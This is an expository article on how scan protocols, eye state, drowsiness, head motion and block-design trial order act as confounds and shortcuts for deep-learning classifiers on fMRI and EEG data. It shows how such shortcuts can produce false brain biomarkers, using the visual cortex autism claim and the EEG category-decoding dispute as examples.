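# Acquisition confounds in deep learning on brain scans: telling a biomarker from a trace of the scan protocol

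## What the scanner records, what the network learns, and how a protocol becomes a shortcut

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records brain activity indirectly, through blood oxygen. Researchers train deep networks on these recordings to predict a diagnosis, then ask which brain regions the prediction depended on. A region that stands out becomes a candidate biomarker, a measurable feature of the brain that tracks the disorder itself, including in new people and under other scan conditions. Vidya, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of critical brain regions for autism diagnosis from fMRI data*, proposed visual cortex as such a marker for autism.

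A scan also reflects how it was acquired. Scanners differ, and some teams ask participants to close their eyes while others ask them to look at a cross. If patients and controls differ in these respects, a network can get the diagnosis right by detecting the scanner or instructions used, and the brain regions that stand out will be the ones these affect. An acquisition confound is a scanning condition that changes the data and is also associated with the diagnosis.

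### From blood oxygen to a table of correlations

When neurons in a patch of cortex become active, they use more oxygen, and within about two seconds the local blood supply rises by more than they need. Blood that has given up its oxygen weakens the magnetic resonance signal, so flushing it out makes the signal slightly stronger. This is the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations*, put its peak at 4 to 6 seconds after the neural activity and its typical size at 0.6 to 0.8% of the baseline. Many other things can obscure a signal that small. A slight head movement distorts it, and a change in breathing alters the carbon dioxide in the blood, which widens the vessels and shifts the signal across the whole brain.

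The link between this signal and neural activity is also looser than textbooks suggest. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, estimated oxygen consumption alongside the BOLD signal in 40 healthy people who did mental arithmetic and recalled events from their lives. In about 40% of the voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan) where the signal changed significantly, oxygen consumption moved the opposite way. They compared one task condition with another, so it is unclear how far the result applies to the correlations discussed below. Still, when a region separates patients from controls on fMRI, the measured difference is in blood oxygenation, and it takes a further argument to conclude that neural activity differs too.

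There are two main kinds of scan. In a task scan, the participant follows a schedule, such as tapping the fingers for 30 seconds and then resting for 30, and the analyst looks for voxels whose signal follows the same schedule. In a resting-state scan, the participant lies still with no task, and the analyst studies spontaneous fluctuations slower than 0.1 cycles per second. Resting-state scans suit patients who cannot manage a task, and they are easy to repeat at many centres. But they have no schedule to check the signal against, so small head movements can be mistaken for real connections between regions, as Koc and colleagues note. "Rest" is also loosely defined, since it usually includes both lying with eyes closed and keeping them fixed on a mark.

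Most diagnostic models work on features computed from the brain scan rather than on the raw sequence of images. A common choice is functional connectivity, the correlation over time between the signals of two regions. Vidya and colleagues computed it in a typical way. They divided each brain into 116 regions using a standard atlas and averaged the signal within each, which gave 116 time series per person. For every pair of regions they computed Pearson's correlation r, which runs from −1 (the two signals always move in opposite directions) to 1 (they rise and fall together). They then applied Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which stretches the ends of the scale so that the values are closer to normally distributed.

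The result is a 116 × 116 table. Its diagonal holds each region's correlation with itself, and the half above the diagonal repeats the half below. That leaves 116 × 115 / 2 = 6,670 distinct correlations between regions, which can be written out in a row and given to a classifier. Vidya and colleagues first used a simpler classifier to pick the 1,000 correlations that best separated the two groups, and gave only those to their network. By this point the data no longer include the original time series or any explicit record of how the scan went, but the way it went may well still affect the correlations. Each region takes part in 115 of them, so a change confined to one region can alter 115 of the 6,670 numbers.

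The network then learns weights that turn a row of correlations into a probability of being a patient. It is trained only on the correlations and the diagnoses. With 6,670 correlations from each of a few hundred people, many different rules will fit the diagnoses about equally well, and the training procedure has no way to select the one based on what a psychiatrist would recognize as the disorder.

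An attribution map scores each input feature or brain region by how much it contributed to the model's output. The scores describe the model, and Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2023) caution in *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* that a model that predicts well may have learned only spurious correlations.

### Confounds and shortcuts

Neuroimaging papers use the word "confound" loosely, often for any nuisance that affects the images. Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda (2017), in *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*, define it more strictly as a variable that affects the image data and whose association with the target differs between the sample and the population of interest, meaning the people the model is intended for. Under this definition, a variable that has the same relation to the diagnosis in both groups is not a confound,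 even if it changes the images a lot.

A clinic that used brain scans to help diagnose autism would give everyone the same instruction, since nobody would yet know who had the condition. Instruction and diagnosis would therefore be independent in the population of interest. Any association between them in a research sample comes only from how the sample was assembled, so it counts as a confound under Rao and colleagues' definition.

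Participants' behaviour is harder to classify than the instructions they receive. Suppose everyone is told to keep their eyes open, but patients close them more often because of their condition. That association might also hold in the clinic, so a model that used it could keep predicting correctly. It would still be wrong to conclude that the patients' visual cortex is built or wired differently, when the difference is how long they had their eyes shut. The definition covers whether the prediction will carry over to new patients, but not what the highlighted region means.

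A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in a particular dataset but isn't what the model is meant to detect. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) did much to popularize the term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, where they illustrated it with a toy experiment. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures arranged in the same way, but no better than chance once the shapes could appear in the other corners, because it had learned location and ignored shape.

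At least three rules would have classified the training pictures correctly: shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). No test on pictures from the same source can tell these rules apart, because they all give the right answers there. The usual test, on a randomly held-back part of the dataset, therefore detects a model that has memorised individual cases but misses one that has learned a shortcut, because the held-back scans contain the same accidental pattern as the training scans. Tests on data from elsewhere are still uncommon. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies that adapted large pretrained models to medical images and could confirm independent external validation in 173 of them, about a quarter.

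The closest medical parallel to a network that learns the scan protocol is a pneumonia detector that Geirhos and colleagues describe. It performed well on chest X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token that appeared on the film. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, it could predict pneumonia reasonably well from the hospital alone.

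### The two conditions

For a protocol to become a shortcut, it must change the features that the model receives, and it must be associated with the label in the training data. An instruction that alters the correlations but is equally common among patients and controls adds noise, which may lower accuracy but cannot point towards a diagnosis. If all the patients were scanned on Tuesdays and all the controls on other days, the weekday would predict the diagnosis perfectly, but a model that receives only correlations could not use it unless the weekday also affected those correlations. Scanners can easily meet both conditions, because they affect the image and can also be associated with the label. *ShortKit-ML*, which presents a toolkit for detecting shortcuts in medical images, cites earlier work in which the model of scanner strongly predicted hip fracture labels.

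A hypothetical example shows how much a shortcut can raise a network's accuracy. In a resting-state study of 100 patients and 100 controls, most of the patients come from a centre that asks participants to keep their eyes open.

| | Eyes open | Eyes closed |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 80 | 20 |
| Controls | 40 | 60 |

A model that uses the correlations only to detect eye state classifies everyone with open eyes as a patient and everyone with closed eyes as a control. It classifies 80 patients and 60 controls correctly, so its accuracy is 140 out of 200, or 70%. Any random split of these 200 people into training and test sets will give roughly the same accuracy. If opening the eyes mainly changes how visual areas correlate with the rest of the brain, the attribution map will highlight visual cortex. The map will correctly describe the model, but a researcher who takes it as a description of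 the disorder will mistake the effect of one centre's instruction to keep the eyes open for an effect of the disorder.

The arithmetic generalises. Let a be the share of patients with open eyes, b the share of controls with open eyes, and q the probability that the model reads a person's eye state correctly, whichever it is. With equal groups, and a larger than b, the expected accuracy is

½ + ½ (a − b)(2q − 1).

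The difference a − b measures how strongly the protocol is associated with the label, and 2q − 1 measures how clearly the protocol shows in the features. The formula multiplies the two, so the model does no better than guessing if either is zero. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, accuracy is the 70% above if the model always identifies the protocol correctly, and falls only to 66% if it misidentifies the protocol for one person in ten.

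At a new centre where everyone keeps their eyes closed, the same model classifies everyone as a control, so it is right half the time on equal groups. At a centre with the opposite imbalance, where 40 of 100 patients and 80 of 100 controls have their eyes open, it is right 60 times in 200, well below chance. A real model would probably combine eye state with some signal from the disorder, so its accuracy would fall less. This makes it harder to judge, because even if some of its accuracy carries over to new centres, its most prominent brain region may still reflect the protocol.

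### Decodable, relied upon, and mistaken for biology

Arguments about acquisition confounds often conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: the scan protocol can be decoded from the data, the model relies on it, and this reliance distorts the researchers' conclusions about the brain.

Decoding is the easiest to show. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something such as the scanning site from a model's internal features or directly from the data. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) ran a probe on the resting-state connectivity of 534 people from six sites of the Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange (ABIDE), a public collection of scans of autistic people and controls. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, site scored 0.81 and diagnosis 0.29. The probe used the raw correlations and the experiment involved no diagnostic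 network, so site can be decoded even when no model relies on it.

Suppose a second model in the invented study ignores eye state and uses a real feature of the disorder, which 70 of the 100 patients and 30 of the 100 controls have. Like the eye-state model, it classifies 140 of the 200 people correctly. Both models receive the same correlations, so a probe on those inputs recovers eye state equally well for either model. Their accuracy differs only when the protocol changes. If everyone keeps their eyes open, the eye-state model drops to 50% while the other stays at 70%, assuming its feature does not depend on eye state.

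*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* examined how medical models treat attributes such as a patient's age. It found that how strongly a model encodes an attribute is a poor measure of how much the model relies on it, since a network can encode information that has little effect on its final decision. Decodability is still worth measuring because it shows whether a shortcut is available and limits how much the model can gain from it. In the formula above, if eye state can barely be decoded, q is close to one half and the shortcut gives almost no advantage.

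How much harm this reliance does depends on what people claim about the model. Somebody who wanted only to sort more scans from the same centres, made in the same way, could use the eye-state model and lose nothing, although a question on a form would be far cheaper. The reliance does harm when people use the model to make claims about the disorder. Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, give the example of head motion. Patients tend to move more in the scanner than controls, so an imaging marker of their condition may mostly reflect movement. The model then sorts people correctly, but the brain regions reported in the resulting paper are related to movement rather than the disorder.

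### The order of work

It makes sense to start with what participants did in the scanner, including whether their eyes were open and whether they fixated, slept or moved, because confounds must be identified before they can be tested. Task scans need the same scrutiny of stimuli, responses and gaze. The next step is to measure how much information about site and cohort the data and the model contain. The attribution map comes after that, when there are earlier findings to compare its regions with. Testing whether the prediction survives a change of protocol then gives the most direct evidence of what the model relies on. Attempts to remove the acquisition signal belong late in the sequence, since a correction can also remove part of the disorder's signal, and that is hard to notice without the earlier measurements. The claim that visual cortex is a marker of autism can be examined with the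 same steps in the same order.

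## Establish what participants did in the scanner: eyes, fixation, sleep and movement

When people lie in a scanner with no task, some keep their eyes open and others close them, some fall asleep, and some move more than others. All of these affect functional connectivity in healthy people, so a model can use any of them as a shortcut if patients and controls differ in it.

### Eye state in healthy people

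*Opening or closing eyes at rest modulates the functional connectivity of V1* (Costumero, Bueichekú and colleagues, 2020) compared 105 healthy adults who rested with their eyes closed with 63 who rested with their eyes open, all in the same scanner. The two groups were similar in age, sex, education and head movement. For each person, the researchers correlated the average signal of the primary visual cortex (V1), where most input from the eyes first reaches the cortex, with the signal of every other voxel in the brain.

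With eyes closed, V1 correlated more strongly with the sensorimotor network, which handles touch and movement, and with the default mode network, a set of regions linked to mind-wandering and memory. With eyes open, it correlated more strongly with the salience network, which is involved in noticing important things. In the rear parts of the default mode network, the correlation with V1 was positive with eyes closed and negative with eyes open.

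The groups contained different people, and differences between them could explain part of this result. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on a shared dataset from Beijing, in which 43 students were scanned in both states, and found the same three networks. The results were also similar with four other definitions of V1 and two other ways of removing noise.

For *The effect of congenital blindness on resting-state functional connectivity revisited*, Guerreiro, Linke and colleagues (2021) scanned the same 28 sighted participants with their eyes open and with their eyes closed. They measured correlations between visual, somatosensory (touch) and auditory regions in the two hemispheres. All four correlations between visual and somatosensory regions were higher with eyes closed (t values from 3.10 to 4.22), as were two of the four between visual and auditory regions. The correlation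 between left and right visual cortex was higher with eyes open. Most correlations between visual and non-visual regions were indistinguishable from zero with eyes open and tended to become clearly positive with eyes closed.

Their second experiment shows that having eyes open or closed can change the result of a comparison between groups. Many earlier studies had reported weaker connectivity between visual cortex and the other sensory areas in blind people, generally after scanning everyone with eyes closed. Guerreiro and colleagues scanned nine people blind from birth and nine sighted people in both states. Six of the eight connections between visual and other sensory regions were weaker in the blind group when eyes were closed, but none were when eyes were open. Closing the eyes raised this connectivity in the sighted group only.

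With only nine people per group, finding no difference with eyes open is weak evidence that none exists. But both groups followed the same instructions, so eye state was unrelated to the label and could not have served as a shortcut. The apparent marker of blindness still depended on eye state. Giving everyone the same instruction removes one route to a false biomarker, but it doesn't show that the difference would appear under another instruction.

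*Brain Reactions to Opening and Closing the Eyes* lists looking at a cross (fixation) as a separate condition from eyes open and eyes closed, although it is often treated as the same as eyes open. The paper cites several studies in which the choice among the three affected how well connectivity findings generalise, particularly in sensory cortex, but at least one earlier comparison of all three found only very small differences. It still makes sense to record fixation separately, because an analyst can merge it with eyes open later but can't separate the two if they were recorded as one category.

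### How well a classifier can read eye state

An average difference between groups does not measure how reliably a model can identify one person's eye state from a single scan. That reliability is q in the accuracy formula for the invented study of 100 patients and 100 controls.

Medvedeva, Knyazeva and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking resting state fMRI connectivity pipelines for classification*, give the most thorough estimate. They used scans of 84 healthy people from St Petersburg and 48 from Beijing, each scanned in both states. The Beijing scans come from the dataset that Costumero and colleagues used for their replication, so the two studies are not fully independent. They processed the data in 256 ways, combining 16 methods of noise removal, four brain atlases and four measures of connectivity. For each combination, they trained a simple linear classifier on scans from one site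 and tested it on scans from the other, which used a different make of scanner.

The best combination classified 81% of scans correctly in one direction and 86% in the other, averaging 84%, where guessing would give 50%. The best average area under the curve was 0.92. This is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen eyes-open scan a higher "open" score than a randomly chosen eyes-closed scan. In the paper's summary, accuracy is about 90% for the top pipelines. Some of them reached that in the easier direction, but 84% is the fairer figure for a new site.

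The choice of connectivity measure mattered most. The best results came from tangent-space connectivity, which describes how each person's table of correlations differs from a group average. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A toolbox for brain network construction and classification (BrainNetClass)*, also found that accuracy depended on the measure. They classified eye state correctly in 71% of cases with ordinary correlations and 80% with a more elaborate measure, while a third measure did no better than guessing.

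In the invented study, where a perfect classification of eye state gave 70% accuracy on the diagnosis, putting q = 0.84 into the formula gives an expected accuracy of ½ + ½ × 0.4 × 0.68, or about 64%. With q = 0.71, it is about 58%. These estimates may be low, because a deep network trained and tested on scans from the same centres may well classify eye state better than a linear classifier applied to scans from a new scanner.

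Medvedeva and colleagues rightly present the robustness of their result as encouraging for connectivity-based classification. It also means that the usual cleaning leaves information about eye state in the data, where it can act as a confound. Their 16 cleaning methods removed estimated head movement, signals from white matter and the fluid around the brain, and in half the cases the average signal of the whole brain. Classification worked less well with some methods than others, and worst with the most aggressive movement correction, but removing the whole-brain average made very little difference.

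This is roughly what one should expect, because these methods target signals that come from outside the grey matter or that the whole brain shares, whereas opening the eyes changes how particular cortical regions relate to each other. The connections that most consistently separated the two states included those between visual and somatomotor regions, which were stronger with eyes closed. A long list of preprocessing steps in a paper's methods section is therefore no evidence that the analysis dealt with eye state.

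### Drowsiness and sleep

Participants told to do nothing in a dark, warm scanner can easily fall asleep. In *Decoding Wakefulness Levels from Typical fMRI Resting-State Data*, Tagliazucchi and Laufs (2014) used a classifier to analyse 1,147 resting-state scans and estimated that a third of participants had lost wakefulness within three minutes and about half within ten. *Sleep duration and resting fMRI functional connectivity* describes how Tagliazucchi and Laufs first studied 71 people who wore scalp electrodes during the scan, a standard way to detect sleep, and then trained the classifier to recognise sleep from fMRI alone.

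Gaez, Attoh-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic functional MRI markers of drowsiness during sleep onset period*, watched for sleep more directly, by filming the eyelids of 41 people during a 45-minute scan. They told participants to stay awake, but 35 fell asleep, and participants were not fully awake for about two-thirds of the time. The researchers had mildly restricted participants' sleep the night before, so drowsiness and sleep would be less common in an ordinary study. As people became drowsier, slow fluctuations in the fMRI signal grew larger, most clearly in sensory areas, including the visual and somatomotor networks. These fluctuations were at around 0.05 cycles per second, within the frequency range that resting-state analyses use.

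Drowsiness also changes the correlations between regions. Joliot, Cremona and colleagues (2024), in *Modulate the impact of the drowsiness on the resting state functional connectivity*, identified drowsy participants by their breathing, which tends to rise and fall in depth about every 30 seconds as people doze off. From 1,370 students with usable recordings, all scanned with eyes closed, they selected 68 who were clearly drowsy for most of the scan and 96 who were clearly alert. Of 73,536 correlations between regions, 65.9% were significantly higher in the drowsy group and none were lower. The effect was strongest in the frontal lobes and in the occipital lobes, which contain the visual cortex. The two groups did not differ in head movement, so matching patients and controls on movement would not have matched them on wakefulness.

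The researchers compared the two extremes and left out about 1,200 people in between, so the effect would be smaller in an ordinary sample. I usually worry less about the direction of an effect than its size, but here the direction depended on the correction.

 

After a correction based on recorded breathing and heartbeat, 30.7% of the correlations still differed between the groups. Removing the average signal of the whole brain cut this to 3.3%, though Joliot and colleagues warn that this step may also remove real signal. After a third correction, which rescaled each person's correlations to a common range, 19.2% differed, and nearly all of these were now higher in the alert group. If patients were sleepier than controls, they could look overconnected or underconnected in the same data, depending on the analyst's choice of correction.

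Patients may well be more or less sleepy than controls, since medication, anxiety and illness all affect alertness. This difference can also confound models that follow connectivity from moment to moment. *On wakefulness fluctuations as a source of BOLD functional connectivity dynamics* sorted short stretches of scan by their pattern of correlations, and the resulting clusters matched wakefulness and the stages of sleep.

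Drowsiness is also hard to separate from eye state. Participants told to keep their eyes open will usually close them if they doze off, so a scan labelled "eyes open" can contain several minutes of closed eyes and light sleep.

### Head movement

Head movement is the best known of these problems and the easiest to measure, because standard software estimates the position of the head in every image. It also differs between autistic people and controls. King, Prigge and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizability and reproducibility of functional connectivity in autism*, analysed both releases of ABIDE, the public autism collection, and a separate group scanned in Utah. The table gives the average movement and standard deviation for each group.

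| Sample | Autism | Controls | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABIDE I (693 people) | 0.11 ± 0.05 | 0.09 ± 0.05 | < 0.001 |
| ABIDE II (709 people) | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.10 ± 0.05 | 0.003 |
| Utah (90 people) | 0.10 ± 0.04 | 0.07 ± 0.02 | 0.002 |

Exclusion thresholds remove the worst scans but don't make the groups equal. The ABIDE differences remained after King and colleagues excluded 437 of the 2,226 scans for excessive movement. They also discarded individual images taken around sudden movements, which removed 18% of the autism group's images and 14% of the controls'.

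A rough calculation shows how much a model could gain from a difference in movement between the groups. If movement follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, a cut-off halfway between the two averages classifies a share Φ(d/2) of people correctly, where d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ABIDE I, d is about 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4, which gives 58%. The published averages are rounded, so the true figure could be between about 54% and 62%. A model given only correlations would do worse, because it has to infer movement from its effects on the correlations.

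To check how much of that effect remains after cleaning, analysts correlate each connection's strength with head movement across people, then average the absolute correlations over all connections. In the 84 people from St Petersburg with eyes closed, Medvedeva and colleagues' best pipelines reduced this average to about 0.08. Chance alone would give about 0.09 in a sample of that size, so those pipelines left no detectable linear trace of movement on average. They used a form of partial correlation, which measures the link between two regions after accounting for the other regions. Other pipelines did less well.

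People at both of Medvedeva and colleagues' sites moved slightly more with their eyes closed than open (0.172 mm against 0.154 mm between successive images in St Petersburg, and 0.106 mm against 0.094 mm in Beijing). Some of an eye-state classifier's accuracy may therefore come from movement.

### The protocol table

The practical step is to build a table with one row per scan before training anything. These are the fields worth collecting.

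| Field | What to enter | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Eye instruction | Closed, open, open with fixation, or unknown | Site protocol, published methods |
| Eye behaviour | Share of images with eyes closed | Camera recording, or the eyeball signal |
| Wakefulness | Reported sleepiness, signs of dozing | Questionnaire, breathing belt, eyelid video |
| Movement | Average movement between images, share of images discarded | Preprocessing output |
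| Timing | Length of scan, order within the session, time of day | Scanner log, image header |
| Participant's condition | Medication, sleep the night before | Clinical record, questionnaire |
| Site and scanner | Centre, model, settings | Image header |

The instruction and the behaviour need separate rows because people don't always follow instructions. Costumero and colleagues knew that participants had followed theirs only from asking them afterwards. About half of Joliot and colleagues' participants reported some sleepiness on a questionnaire, but the researchers chose not to classify people by their answers. People don't always remember dozing off, and some may not want to admit it.

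Scan length belongs in the table because participants become more likely to fall asleep as a scan goes on. If a clinic scans patients for less time than controls, the controls have more time to fall asleep.

The next step is to cross-tabulate each field with the diagnosis, first over the whole dataset and then within each site. Both tables are necessary because a field can be related to the diagnosis in the pooled data even if every site treats patients and controls alike. The 80/20 and 40/60 split in the invented study could arise if one site kept everyone's eyes open and scanned 80 patients and 40 controls, while another kept everyone's eyes closed and scanned 20 patients and 60 controls. The instruction would be unrelated to the diagnosis within each site, but a model trained on the pooled data could still use it to predict the diagnosis.

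For a field with two values, the accuracy a model can reach from that field alone depends on the gap between patients and controls, a − b in the accuracy formula. With groups of equal size, a gap of 10 percentage points allows at most 55% accuracy.

A significance test is unsuitable here because it assesses whether an imbalance could have arisen by chance, and a network can learn from a chance imbalance just as well as from a systematic one. With many fields, or fields such as movement that vary continuously, it is simpler to train a small classifier on the protocol table alone and measure how well it predicts the diagnosis on held-out people. If it reaches 65% and the brain model reaches 68%, the brain model's performance may come largely from differences in protocol.

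### When nobody recorded eye state

Costumero and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which about 18% of recent resting-state studies did not report whether participants had their eyes open or closed. The first step is to ask the centre that made the scans. If the centre doesn't know, or if the question is what participants actually did, it may be possible to tell from the images, because many fMRI scans include the eyeballs.

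In *Measuring eye states in functional MRI*, Brodoehl, Witte and Klingner (2016) asked 14 people to open and close their eyes every 27 seconds. Closed eyes move less and usually roll upwards, so the eyeball appears brighter and its long axis tilts. The researchers set thresholds for brightness and angle from 90% of each person's images and used them to label the remaining 10%. The labels agreed with the instructions for 95% of images, or 93% after the researchers had warped each brain to a standard shape.

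These figures don't apply directly to a resting-state scan. The method treats a person's highest and lowest values as examples of closed and open eyes, so it works only if the scan contains both. If someone kept their eyes closed throughout, the method could still label some of their images as open. The researchers also had no independent record of eye state for most participants, so they were measuring agreement with the instructions.

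Frey, Nau and Doeller (2021), in *Magnetic resonance-based eye tracking using deep neural networks*, did not need a separate threshold for each person. Their free software, DeepMReye, uses a deep network to estimate where a person is looking from the signal in the eyeballs and the tissue behind them. They trained a version of it to estimate the share of each image's acquisition time during which the eyes were closed, using camera recordings as the ground truth, and tested it on people who were not in the training data. When they counted an image as "closed" if the eyes were shut for more than 10% of that time, the network classified 89.9% of images correctly. Balanced accuracy, which gives open and closed images equal weight, was 84.6%, and the area under the curve was 0.92.

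That test used people from a single dataset, so accuracy on another centre's scans could be lower. Frey and colleagues did test gaze direction across datasets, and the typical error rose from 1.14 to 2.78 degrees, even among the 80% of participants with the most reliable estimates. Anyone using the software on an old dataset should first test it on scans from the same centre for which the eye state is known. The network also outputs an estimate of its own error, which helps to find scans where it has failed.

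Mistakes on single images matter less when the aim is to describe a whole scan. If the software correctly labels 85% of images with open eyes and 85% of images with closed eyes, someone who kept their eyes open throughout will appear to have them closed about 15% of the time, and someone who kept them closed will appear to have them closed about 85% of the time. The two are easy to tell apart if the errors are spread evenly across people. A person who dozed for part of the scan will fall in between.

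The eyeball signal also has the advantage of coming from outside the brain. Estimating wakefulness from brain connectivity, as Tagliazucchi and Laufs did, is riskier in a diagnostic study. If the disorder changes connectivity, a classifier trained on healthy sleepers may misclassify awake patients as asleep, and correcting for its output could remove part of the disorder's signal.

None of this works if the data don't include the eyeballs. Some scans cut them off, and many shared datasets contain only the brain or only a table of correlations. In that case the protocol table should keep "unknown" as a separate category for eye state, and the analyst can calculate the possible range of the imbalance. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients had their eyes open, 20 had them closed and 20 are unknown, while 40 of 100 controls had their eyes open, 40 had them closed and 20 are unknown. The share of patients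 with open eyes then lies between 60% and 80%, and the share of controls between 40% and 60%. The difference could be from zero to 40 points, so eye state alone could support an accuracy of 50% to 70%. It could therefore explain the result of a diagnostic model that scores 68% on these scans.

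## Check the task and the stimuli: order, responses and gaze

Task scans contain more possible shortcuts for a model than resting-state scans do. A model can exploit the order of the trials, the participant's responses, where the participant looked, or the stimuli themselves. The clearest evidence comes from decoding studies, which use brain recordings to predict what a person was seeing or doing. Researchers can't reassign a diagnosis, but in a decoding study they can show the same pictures again in a different order and check whether the model is still accurate.

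### Blocked order

In *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification* (2017), Spampinato, Palazzo and colleagues showed six people 2,000 photographs, 50 from each of 40 categories such as pandas and pianos, while recording electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp. Their deep network identified the category from about half a second of EEG with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

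All 50 photographs of a category appeared one after another in a 25-second block. The researchers put 80% of the photographs in the training set and split the rest between validation and test. No photograph was in two sets, but each test photograph was shown in the same block as about 40 training photographs. EEG signals drift slowly, partly because the skin's electrical potential changes, so recordings made seconds apart resemble each other whatever is on the screen. A network could therefore get the category right by recognising the block.

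Li, Johansen and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*. When they trained on five of the original participants and tested on the sixth, accuracy fell to chance. When they removed the slow part of the signal, the original network's accuracy fell from about 93% to about 32%. The 93% came from the released code and is slightly higher than the published figure.

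They also made new recordings with the same photographs, once in blocks and once in random order. In one analysis of the random-order recordings, they gave every photograph in a block the same arbitrary label, so the labels depended only on when a photograph appeared, not on what it showed. The table shows one participant's results from *Training on the test set?* (Li, Johansen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper. "Filtered" means they kept only signals between 14 and 71 cycles per second.

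| Order | Labels | Linear classifier, unfiltered | Deep network, unfiltered | Linear classifier, filtered | Deep network, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Category | 100.0% | 85.9% | 4.5% | 60.5% |
| Random | Category | 2.7% | 2.1% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Random | Arbitrary, one per block | 100.0% | 95.4% | 2.7% | 47.7% |

When the photographs were shown in random order, neither classifier could identify the category. With arbitrary labels, accuracy on the unfiltered signal was nearly perfect, even though the photographs in a block shared only their timing. After filtering, the linear classifier failed, but the deep network still scored well above chance.

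Five of the six original authors contributed to a reply, *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020). In it, Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues accepted that drift had inflated the 83% accuracy but argued that a real effect remained, because a newer network reached about 49% on the original recordings when they kept only frequencies from 55 to 95 cycles per second. They also tested their models on the 10 seconds of blank screen between blocks. If drift identified the block, the models should have assigned these recordings to the category shown just before or just after. The models did so 4% to 9% of the time, against 5% by chance.

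In their reply, Palazzo and colleagues also reported a new experiment that showed the pictures in random order. With arbitrary block labels and standard filtering, their best accuracy was 15.8% when they pooled the participants and 19.6% when they trained a separate model for each one. They attributed Li and colleagues' much higher accuracies to recordings that lasted over 23 minutes without a reported break, compared with about 4 minutes in the original study. They argued that bored participants stop attending to the pictures, which leaves mostly drift to classify. They also objected to training a separate model for each participant, because pooling makes it harder to exploit one person's drift.

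These are reasonable explanations for why drift was stronger in one laboratory than in the other. They don't establish that the remaining 49% came from seeing the pictures, because the test and training photographs still came from the same blocks. With true category labels, the models in the reply also performed at chance on the new random-order recordings. Palazzo and colleagues attribute this to the rapid mixing of categories, which they say suppresses the brain's response.

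Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues slowed the presentation down in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*. One person saw 40,000 photographs in random order over ten sessions, each for two seconds with a one-second pause, and took regular breaks. The average response to the pictures was clear in all 100 runs, so the participant was evidently looking at them. The best of eight classifiers reached 7.0%, and the network behind the 49% result scored 2.5%, which is chance. The study had only one participant, and its team overlaps with the critics, but the dataset had 20 times as many trials per person as the original. Most of the original accuracy must have come from drift, and probably most of the 49% did too.

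The drift also affected brain maps. Some of the original authors had used the same recordings to map which electrodes mattered for each category. Li and colleagues point out that these maps show where the signal encodes the arbitrary state of a block, so they give no information about how the brain recognises a panda.

### Splitting by run

The dispute is about EEG, but fMRI signals are also correlated over both short and long periods. The scanner drifts, the head settles and the participant grows drowsy. The BOLD response is slow, so responses to trials a few seconds apart overlap.

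An fMRI session usually consists of several runs, which are continuous recordings of a few minutes each, separated by pauses. The standard protection is to split by run, so that all the data from a run go into either training or testing. This works only if each run contains every condition. If participants see faces in one run and houses in the next, no split can separate the effect of the condition from the effect of the run.

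The order must also vary between runs. One participant in Li and colleagues' study saw the blocked photographs three times, twice in the same order. On unfiltered data, a classifier trained on one recording and tested on another performed above chance when the two recordings shared an order, and at chance when they didn't. Splitting the data by run would not have caught this, because a classifier can recognise a category that always comes third from the drift typical of that point in a recording.

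Blocks give a stronger signal than mixed trials, as Palazzo and colleagues rightly say, and they are safe if every condition has several blocks in each run, in varying order, and the analyst keeps each run whole when dividing the data into training and test sets. Filtering out slow drift helps but can't replace these precautions, because a common fMRI filter removes only fluctuations with periods longer than about 128 seconds, which leaves differences between one 30-second block and the next.

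For a finished study, the simplest check is to repeat the analysis with whole runs held out. A second check is to give each block a meaningless label, split the trials as the original study did, and measure how accurately the model predicts those labels. If its accuracy is 40% where chance is 10%, then 45% accuracy with the real labels is only weak evidence that the model detects the brain's response to the stimuli.

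Published methods often leave out the details a reader needs to check this. Li and colleagues examined 122 papers that classified EEG recordings. About a third seemed free of the problem, about a third seemed to have it, and the rest gave too little detail to tell. In about a dozen, researchers introduced the problem themselves by reusing shared data from a carefully designed blocked experiment in a way the original team had not planned for.

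Diagnostic studies can have a blocked order on a much longer timescale. If a centre scans its patients in the first year and its controls in the second, any slow change in the scanner, or an upgrade between the two years, separates the groups. Assigning each person to either the training set or the test set does not remove this confound, but alternating patients and controls throughout the study protects against it. Afterwards, an analyst can train a classifier to tell early controls from late ones. If it succeeds, a diagnostic model could use the scan date as a shortcut, although age or recruitment may also have changed over the period.

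### Responses and difficulty

Task conditions usually differ in more than what a researcher wants to study. People respond faster in one condition than another, make more mistakes, or press a different button, and each of these affects the fMRI signal.

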